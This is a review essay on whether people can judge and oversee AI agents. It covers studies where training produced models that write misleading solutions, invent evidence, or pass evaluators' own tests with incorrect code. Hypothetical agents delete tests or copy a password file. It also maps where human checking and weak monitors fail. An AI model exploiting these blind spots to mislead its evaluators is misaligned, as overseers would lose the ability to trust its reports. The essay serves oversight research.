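Dragan and Srinivasa had to guess what movement people expected from a robot. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured people's expectations of language models directly. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, arithmetic and moral reasoning.

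For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to find pairs where it did, and collected 18,972 examples in total. They then trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict when people would change their minds. When shown one pair that changed people's expectations and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was correct was right 60% of the time. People's expectations therefore follow patterns that a designer can learn from data.

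Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions to estimate how well eight models would match people's expectations. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched best when people would use a model for any question they thought it had at least an even chance of getting right, and worst when they required 99% confidence. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident when mistakes have serious consequences.

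The second result is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, so people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly and the best model roughly 61%. With 500 sampled pairs of questions per model, that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence better supports the conclusion that people expected too much of every model on the questions it failed.

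For an observer model of an agent, what people expect the agent to do matters more than whether they expect it to be right. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. Participants in a laboratory predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in a series of decision problems, such as how to divide money. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In the bug-fixing example, a developer may likewise be predicting what a human colleague would do. Expectations may have changed since these studies, because people now have much more experience with language models.

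A designer who knew what evaluators believed could also correct for their mistakes. Lang and Forré propose treating feedback as a judgment of the behavior the evaluator thinks took place. Approval of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object would teach the system that evaluators like grasping. Approval of the coding agent's work would count in favor of fixing bugs, even if the agent had only deleted a test. The proposal is theoretical and requires a good enough model of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but haven't tried it.

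### Training solutions to be checkable

OpenAI tried training a language model to write text that is easier to check, rather than modeling people's expectations. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers to grade-school math problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

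The researchers then trained two models against each other in repeated rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It had about a thousandth of the larger model's training compute.
2. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
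3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

Without the sneaky role, the prover could earn rewards by exploiting the verifier's mistakes. The sneaky solutions expose those mistakes so that the verifier can learn to avoid them. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a new way to fool the verifier.

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been on the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The helpful prover's own accuracy rose only half as much as that of the model trained purely for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*,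 Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%.

Training against a small model helped people, which is remarkable because the prover had no information about what people find clear. But the incorrect solutions in the main test came from the helpful prover, so they were mostly unintended errors. Only a pilot study with ten contractors tested people on the sneaky solutions, and they became worse at judging these over the rounds. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The experiment is good evidence that such training makes cooperative work easier for people to check, but it gives little reason to think the training protects them from deception. The training also produces a model that can write subtly misleading solutions on request.

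The method's results depended on the verifier's size. With a verifier ten times smaller, the prover produced repetitive nonsense, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems. The method also needs problems with known answers, which developers often lack for the tasks that are hardest to check.

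Kim and Lee tried to remove the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems. The other, the translator, rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it, but keeps the final answer. On a similar set of problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's own version of OpenAI's method. That version had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may explain much of its low score. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to judge. Since the translator keeps the solver's answers, it also writes up the 43% that are wrong, so the method depends on the verifier or a person spotting these.

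In both experiments, legibility is about whether people can check that an answer is correct, not whether they can tell what goal the system is pursuing. An agent could write a fully checkable explanation of its bug fix without mentioning that it also copied a password file.

### Method, analogy and failure

Bayesian inference about goals carries over, provided that the observer can conclude that none of the candidate goals fits and estimates the probabilities from how agents actually behave. So does Dragan and Srinivasa's way of finding a limit, which was to test people on increasingly exaggerated robot paths. Kirchner and colleagues did something similar when they compared the original model's solutions with its solutions after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of training for correctness. They say they could have stopped training earlier to keep the solutions legible, but knew of no principled way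 to choose when. One option is to keep testing people on problems with known answers and stop training when their accuracy starts to fall.

For language agents, the trust region of predictability is so far only an analogy. A designer would first need a measure of surprise to replace path cost, and evidence that it matches what surprises people. Vafa and colleagues' work suggests that such a measure could be learned from data, but theirs predicts whether people expect a model to answer correctly, not what actions they expect it to take.

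The formulas based on path length fail for language agents, because a harmful step may add almost nothing to a long task. The assumption that a fixed list contains the agent's real goal also fails. Misleading people makes a robot's path longer, since a robot that feints toward the wrong cup has to travel back, but a language agent can write a false report as easily as a true one. An evaluator therefore also needs evidence not written by the agent, such as an independent log of its commands or a test file it had no permission to edit.

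## Can people still read and judge the work of language agents?

Even with an independent log and a protected test file, someone has to read what the agent wrote and judge whether the result is right. These are different skills. A manager can understand an agent's whole report and still approve a faulty program, and a tester can reject an unreadable program because its output is wrong. Researchers have recently measured both skills, though mostly in separate studies.

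### Sentences that take more effort

Many users complain that AI-generated text has become harder to understand. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for the cause in grammar. They counted constructions that psychologists have linked to difficulty in reading:

- pairs of words that never occur side by side in a large collection of reference text
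- long gaps between words that belong together, such as a subject and its verb
- relative clauses without "that", as in "the file the agent changed"
- three or more nouns in a row, as in "backup path error"
- nouns turned into verbs, as in "calendar the meeting"
- things that act like living beings, as in "the function swallows the error"

The study used chats, coding sessions and school essays collected from 14 models in September and October 2026. Nine were at or near the frontier, and five were small open models. The analysis of the coding sessions covered only the messages in which a model reported back to the user, which are the ones a supervisor would read.

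All nine larger models used more rare word pairs and more verbs that normally need a living subject than human writers did. Most also left longer gaps between related words and stacked more nouns. But the human writers in the word pair and verb comparisons were US students in grades 6 to 12, so their simpler writing could explain part of those differences.

Clark and colleagues therefore added a comparison that didn't depend on human writers. They had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly keeps the meaning but replaces the wording. If a construction becomes rarer after translation, the model could have said the same thing another way but didn't. Text from most of the larger models lost rare word pairs, nouns used as verbs and relative clauses without "that". Translation tends to make any text more ordinary, but text from the small Llama models changed much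 less. Within the Olmo family of open models, the change grew from the base model to the instruction-following model to the reasoning model. This suggests that the later stages of training matter more than the human text the models first learned from.

Newer models are not always worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower (lower is better) than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the 95% intervals didn't overlap in eight of those 19.

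Clark and colleagues measured features of text but did not test readers. The research they rely on is mostly about how long people take to read a sentence or how their brains respond to it. An evaluator who reads more slowly may still reach the right verdict, given enough time.

### What a length penalty does to grammar

Clark and colleagues suspect that the difficult constructions come from training on tasks where a program checks the answer. Such training rewards a correct answer whether or not a person could follow the text, and a limit on length then favors dense wording. They tested part of this idea by training a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each correct sentence earned one point, minus a penalty λ for every token.

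Many of the sentences had a short and a long form, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". Both earned full credit. People are more likely to include "that" when the following words are hard to predict.

Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model omit an optional "that" more than 98% of the time. With a KL penalty, the model moved toward the short forms more gradually. According to a formula in the paper, the best policy multiplies the odds of the short form by exp(λΔ/β), where Δ is the number of tokens saved and β is the price of a nat. If the original model used both forms equally often and the short one saves a single token, the experiment's KL setting of β = 0.04 gives these shares:

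| Length penalty λ per token | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of the short form | 50% | 56% | 68% | 92% |

The KL penalty therefore slows the change but can't stop it if the pressure for brevity is strong enough.

With neither penalty, the model's preference for the short form ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. The reward didn't favor either form, so nothing kept the model near the human mixture. This may matter as much to evaluators as the more prominent results, because it shows that a model can lose human writing habits without any pressure to be brief.

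The preference for short forms spread to similar phrases that the model hadn't practiced, such as "was sure the door was locked". Only one of four unrelated constructions shifted, and only without the KL penalty. Clark and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and it doesn't show that length penalties caused the difficult constructions in frontier models. Pressure for brevity can't be the only cause of unreadable text, because training for correct answers in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments made solutions longer and harder to follow.

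### Reasoning that a weaker reader can use

An evaluator may also want to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how much that text helps a less capable reader. They took reasoning that had led a strong model to a correct answer and had a weak model try to finish the problem from many portions of it, ranging from the first 2% to the whole text. The text's transfer utility is the weak model's average accuracy across these portions. A model that jumps straight to its answer is concise but leaves out steps a weaker reader would need.

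Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th in transfer utility. Across the data set, they report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that the most capable models tend to write less helpful reasoning.

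The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than the correlation suggests. Kimi K2 Thinking was third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 was near the top on both. A correlation calculated from the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether helpful reasoning is easier to check, using weak models as monitors to judge whether a piece of reasoning was correct. In mathematics, when the monitors flagged an error, they were right much more often for models with high transfer utility (a correlation of 0.90 for errors that the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for natural ones). On the logic puzzles, the monitors were also right more often when they flagged an error, but they didn't catch more of the errors. On the science questions, the benefit disappeared once the researchers accounted for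 the length of the text.

They suggest that a weak monitor can recheck a line of algebra but can't check a claim about chemistry without knowing the chemistry. Clear writing should likewise help people who could judge each step if they saw it, but it can't supply knowledge they lack. But the readers in this study were all small language models, and Roytburg and colleagues note that people may find different texts easy to follow.

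Evaluators also can't check reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested human judgment directly by asking 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to supervise a coding agent. Each person worked on six short tasks, such as adding up a member's charges. The agent's program was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests.

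The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the program, run it on their own examples, reread the requirements and question the agent. They moved on when the tests passed and they were satisfied.

People supervising a coding agent fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed it. Earlier research on experts suggested that people may stay confident when their judgment fails, and this study shows it directly for supervisors of a coding agent.

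Success rose with programming skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the rates for those two groups are imprecise. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This may be because people who delegate work to agents rarely find out which defects they missed.

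Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what people did before they accepted a defective program:

| What the participant did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the agent had broken | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't recognize it | 5 |
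| Recognized the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 misses, people did some checking of their own, but most of it couldn't have exposed the defect. In the billing task, for example, the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. People were much better at interpreting the right evidence than at thinking of how to get it. When they did produce output that exposed a defect, they recognized the problem in 30 of 35 cases.

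The type of defect also mattered. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a program that merged two gym classes when one ended at the exact moment the next began. Hardly anyone thought to test that case. People spent longer on the gym program than on the billing program (8.7 minutes against 6.1), so lack of effort doesn't explain the difference.

Attention still played a part in whether participants caught defects. After the first three tasks, they learned how their programs had done, including any defects they had missed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 afterward. They checked about as often, but their checks were better targeted. One participant described suspecting a trap. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

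The effect of a visible failure may not last. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a program that failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is tentative.

Counting someone's actions isn't enough to tell a developer whether they are really checking. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing on the defects they fixed, when they may have been reading or thinking, compared with 43% on the ones they missed. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough, out of 5, on the one they fixed. However, they gave this rating at the end of the task, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

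The tasks were much smaller than the work people now give to agents, and the researchers had planted the defects. Some participants said they would have checked more if a mistake had mattered. The 39% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many defects professional programmers miss at work. Participants who missed a defect were active, but little of their activity was aimed at it, and that pattern is more likely than the success rate to hold at work.

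### A clearer display and more misplaced confidence

An evaluator can at least run code that an agent writes, but when an agent searches the web for an answer, the evaluator often has only a record of the pages it visited and what it concluded. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check such records in Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

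In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Many participants found the record of the agent's actions long and repetitive.

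The researchers then designed three shorter displays. Participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct:

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The ranking is weak evidence, because each display came with different tasks and the first column rests on only about 23 judgments per display. The reasons people gave for their mistakes are more useful. When they approved a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and one said they might have approached it similarly.

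This is a problem for the idea that a system is easier to judge when it does what people expect. In the robot studies, a plan was explicable if it was close to the one an observer expected. Some of these agents followed a plan like that but made a mistake in carrying it out. Because the plan was familiar, people had a reason to approve the result without checking the step that had gone wrong.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers let participants search the web and asked them to spend about five minutes on each answer.

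With the new display, participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the original. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of only two judgments out of 48.

The published averages imply that participants approved 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that they rejected with the original display.

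Their confidence changed more:

| Average confidence, out of 7 | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Approved a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the original display, people were less sure when they approved a wrong answer than when they approved a correct one. A developer could have used that doubt, for instance by having a second person check every hesitant approval. With the new display, the difference disappeared. The numbers are small, and the 95% interval for the rise in confidence on wrongly approved answers only just excludes zero, so this needs a larger study.

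The green check marks may have contributed. The new layout made the agent's claims easier to find, but the researchers had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display still showed a check mark.

### Does training for approval make people err more?

None of these studies changed how the agent was trained, so they can't show whether optimization makes its mistakes harder to spot. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having people judge a language model's work before and after RLHF. Besides the timed reading task described earlier, they used a programming task in which ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The students could write their own tests and run the program.

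| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved the model's work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was correct barely more often. With one of the reward models, people judged the work less accurately than they would have by guessing.

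Less effort doesn't explain the rise. The readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The time limit stayed the same, so it can't have caused the rise by itself, though it may have left people too little time to notice that an argument was misleading.

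The programming task shows how a model can adapt to the way people check its work. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, they found incorrect programs that passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so people had to rely more on their tests.

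In the reading task, the model got better at defending wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

### What the failed replication leaves standing

The training behind these results had serious faults. Chandna and colleagues showed that the cut passages were one. They also found that the reward model for the reading task was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When the model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, training teaches little except persuasion.

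When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model but left both faults in place, its accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the reward hacking disappeared. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup. However, they tested only one of the three setups in the table, the reading task with the general reward model.

The original team replies in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that they withheld the passage on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics object that the original paper presents the training as standard practice but mentions neither choice.

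The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody has examined it as closely. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused people. The critics think these faults could explain part of the effect, but would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of it. The rise in errors, measured with ten evaluators, was only just significant (p = 0.049).

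The result shows that optimizing a model against a poor judge can make its outputs harder to assess than before, even when people try just as hard. This holds whether or not ordinary RLHF produces such misleading work.

### Which of these failures would familiar behavior prevent?

Keeping an agent's behavior familiar helps only with mistakes that unfamiliarity causes, and most of the mistakes in these studies seem to have other causes. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were ordinary slips in short programs, such as keeping the first of two records instead of the latest. An agent restricted to conventional code could have made all of them. In the Magentic-UI studies, people sometimes approved a wrong answer because the plan was familiar.

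Familiarity depends on the person, however. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they understood what a program should produce but not all of how it worked, so they accepted the code and ran the tests. Conventional code can be as strange to a beginner as an odd solution is to an expert. An agent that kept to simpler programs might have helped such people, but the researchers didn't test this.

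Wen and colleagues' results are mixed. A limit on departures from the original model could have helped with the tangled programs by keeping the code readable. But the trained model also made fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators look for first, and its arguments were more coherent. In those respects, its wrong answers looked more like good work than the original model's did. Staying close to the original model would have preserved the clumsy errors that people caught, whereas rewarding work that looks normal would not have, and could have made wrong answers even harder to spot.

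In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on automation and argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. People who must approve one request after another stop reading the requests closely, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They also tend to accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong, and they lose skills they no longer practice. Some of this evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from users' own reports, so the size of these effects for language agents is uncertain.

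Close supervision also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents on web pages designed to manipulate users, for example by making consent to advertising look compulsory. Human supervision helped the agents avoid these tricks, though some still worked. It also narrowed the supervisors' attention and added to their mental load.

Familiar behavior could even make excess trust worse, because people have more reason to stop checking an agent that nearly always does what they expect. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person described checking an agent's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job.

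Each cause should leave a different trace, so a developer could find out which one is at work before choosing a remedy:

| Cause of the mistake | What a test would show | Would familiar behavior help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar behavior | The same people make more mistakes on strange work than on ordinary work of equal difficulty | Yes |
| Inattention | Accuracy rises after a warning | No |
| Time pressure | Accuracy rises when people have longer | Only if familiar work is quicker to check |
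| Excess trust | Accuracy falls after a run of correct results | No, and it might do harm |
| A well-hidden defect | Attentive people miss it, but recognize it once they see the right test | No |

Several causes can act together. Someone short of time may fall back on trust, and a confusing program may wear down a person's attention.

None of the studies separated the effect of familiarity from that of the other factors. A researcher could do so by planting the same defect in two programs that produce identical output, one written conventionally and the other unconventionally. Comparable groups of programmers would each check one version, with the same time limit and tools. Any difference in how often they caught the defect would measure how much familiarity helps, and the misses on the conventional program would show how much of the problem remains even when the code is familiar.

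## What is lost by staying inside the region, and what are the alternatives?

Even if evaluators judge familiar behavior better, some of the best behavior is unfamiliar, and a system restricted to familiar behavior would miss it. The best-known example is AlphaGo's 37th move in a game it went on to win. Experts first took the move for a mistake, and AlphaGo's own model of human play put the chance of a person choosing it at about one in 10,000.

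At those odds, the limits discussed earlier would have almost ruled the move out if the base policy imitated human players. Best-of-N selection would need about 7,000 samples for an even chance of including it once. A policy that always played it would diverge from the base policy nearly as much on that one move as Cohen and colleagues' stricter teacher could over a whole conversation. The losses measured so far are milder. MONA agents usually score lower on the training reward, and OpenAI's helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for correct answers.

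### Why Go is a favorable case

The rules of Go define winning exactly, and AlphaGo learned from the results of games, so its training didn't depend on people liking its moves. Strange moves aren't always good, and two games later AlphaGo answered an unexpected move by Lee with several odd moves that were bad, and lost. Spectators found both the good and the bad moves baffling, and learned which were which from how the games went.

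Most tasks have no such score. Whether a developer should then look outside the region depends on how much unfamiliar behavior varies in quality, compared with how badly people misjudge it. In the earlier selection example, true value varied equally among the 9,900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar candidates. Suppose unfamiliar behavior varies more, with worse disasters and better ideas, while the evaluator's errors on it keep their standard deviation of 3:

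| Standard deviation of true value among unfamiliar candidates | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value of the best unfamiliar candidate, picked with an exact score | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| True value of the unfamiliar candidate that the evaluator rates highest | 0.8 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| True value of the familiar candidate that the evaluator rates highest | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Discarding unfamiliar behavior breaks even at a standard deviation of about 2.4. Above that, the developer loses more value on average by discarding it than by accepting the evaluator's mistakes. But the unfamiliar pick is still risky. In the last column, its true value is typically about 2 points above or below the average, compared with 0.1 for the familiar pick, which matters if a bad result would be hard to undo. The developer also rarely knows which column applies, although in Go, playing more games would reveal it.

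### Teaching the evaluator

A developer can instead try to enlarge the competence region by teaching people about the system. Dragan and Srinivasa tested a simple version called familiarization, in which people watch a robot move in many situations.

Twenty-five people recruited online watched videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 different places on a table. The researchers told them to try to learn how the robot moves and showed the simplest movements first. Before and after this training, each person took a test with six situations. They imagined how the robot would reach for the bottle, then watched three videos and chose the one that matched, or said that none did. A second group did the same with less natural motion, in which the robot used its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would.

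| Share of correct choices | Fairly natural motion | Less natural motion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62% | 34% |
| After training | 77% | 48% |

Both groups improved by about 15 percentage points, so naturalness made little difference to how much people learned. But even after training, people in the second group did worse than untrained people in the first. When the more natural movement was one of their options, they chose it slightly more often than the movement the robot actually made (48% against 43%).

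When Dragan raised the number of training examples from 13 to 21 and then 29, accuracy on the less natural motion did not rise. It was lower with 29 examples, possibly by chance. With the fairly natural motion, people reached 84% accuracy in situations they had seen during training, but did not improve on two bottle positions at the edge of the range, which the training had left out. They still felt confident that they could predict the robot, rating themselves 5.8 out of 7 on average.

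In another experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they could while feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them. After training, they stood about seven inches closer. Their average distance was near the true safe distance, but half of them were now too close. Dragan suggests that less predictable motion may sometimes be safer because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much.

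These experiments measured whether people could predict what the robot would do, not whether they could tell good motion from bad. Someone who can predict a system's behavior exactly may still be unable to judge whether the system should behave that way.

Schut and colleagues came closer to teaching judgment in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The chess program AlphaZero learned without studying human games, and they searched its internal workings for ideas that human play lacks. They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, along with AlphaZero's moves. Afterward, all four found AlphaZero's move more often in new positions based on the same ideas.

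Results from four of the world's best players are weak evidence about ordinary evaluators. Chess also has the same advantage as Go, since AlphaZero's results had already shown that its ideas win games. Without such evidence, a developer who teaches evaluators to appreciate a system's unfamiliar ideas may be teaching them to approve its mistakes. If people agree with the system more often after the lesson, that doesn't show whether they learned to recognize good ideas or to approve bad ones.

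### Correcting for what the evaluator misunderstood

A developer can also leave the evaluator's mistakes in place and correct for them afterward. As described earlier, Lang and Forré propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe behavior by its features, such as whether a program works or contains a security vulnerability, and assume that value is a weighted sum:

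V(τ) = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ(τ)

J(τ) = Σ wᵢ · bᵢ(τ)

- xᵢ(τ) is how strongly feature i is really present in trajectory τ.
- bᵢ(τ) is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present.
- wᵢ is how much the evaluator cares about that feature.

The evaluator therefore has the right values but applies them to mistaken beliefs. A human belief model specifies the features, their real strengths x, their believed strengths b, and the range of weights the designer considers possible. The designer doesn't know the weights and must infer them from the ratings.

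One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns a vulnerability that an evaluator overlooks. Here is a smaller version with invented numbers, in which all four programs work:

| Program | Simple? | Really vulnerable? | Evaluator believes it is vulnerable? | Judged value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | 2 | 2 |
| B | Yes | No | No | 3 | 3 |
| C | No | Yes | No | 2 | −3 |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | −3 | −3 |

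The rating of program A shows that working is worth 2 points, and the rating of B shows that simplicity adds 1. The rating of C doesn't show how much a vulnerability matters, because the evaluator didn't know C had one. The rating of D shows that a vulnerability lowers a rating by 5 points, so the designer can correct the rating of C from 2 to −3, even though the evaluator never found its vulnerability.

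Ordinary training assumes that the evaluator sees everything, so it sets b equal to x. C and D then look like identical programs rated 2 and −3, and the best-fitting penalty for a vulnerability is only 2.5 points. If evaluators noticed one vulnerability in ten, the estimate would fall to 0.5 points. A system would then gain by adding a vulnerability whenever this made a program simpler.

Lang and Forré prove that this correction works if the real features of every possible trajectory can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the evaluator's beliefs about the examples. Without program D, this condition would fail, because beliefs that contain no vulnerability can't be combined to produce one. The ratings would then fit any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one that rewards them. In practice, people must notice a problem sometimes, but not every time. Even the hardest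 defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' study might qualify, since one person in 12 fixed it.

Prior knowledge can make up for missing examples. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates stories that differ in four features, and four stories are enough to work out how much weight the child gives each feature. If the designer already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, three stories are enough.

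It is harder to find out what the evaluator believed. In the table, the designer had to know that the evaluator missed the vulnerability in C but caught the one in D. A designer who knows this could instead tell the evaluator about C and ask for a new rating. Small rating errors can also grow when the evaluator's belief is weak. If the evaluator had only a faint suspicion about D, with a believed strength of 0.1 instead of 1, an error of half a point in the rating would shift the estimated penalty for a vulnerability by five points.

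The method would therefore be most useful where nobody can list the relevant facts but a large AI model represents them internally. Lang and Forré suggest using two versions of such a model. The first reads the full trajectory. The second stands in for the evaluator. It is either prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or is an earlier, less capable version that might miss the same things people do. The designer learns a scoring rule that reproduces the evaluator's ratings from the second version's internal features, then applies that rule to the first version's internal features.

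This method needs a stand-in that misses what the evaluator misses, which Lang and Forré call the most speculative part of their proposal. A model can imitate a person's answers while its internal features still represent the vulnerability. In that case, the designer would learn from C that vulnerabilities are harmless, as in ordinary training. Nobody has shown that the method works on a real task.

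### Checking the result by machine

Lang and Forré's full model would have to contain knowledge that no evaluator has. For example, they wrote in 2025 that only a vastly superhuman model could determine whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is true. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of it, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, which is too long for any person to check.

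Nobody had to, because Alpöge released it as a formal proof in the language Lean. In a formal proof, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), every step goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, so a computer can check it. Such proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, AI systems began to write formal proofs in days.

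A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept every step.

Only the first of these requires people to judge mathematics, and they judge a short statement instead of 17 million lines. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted that statement because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Computers did the rest, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker went through the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

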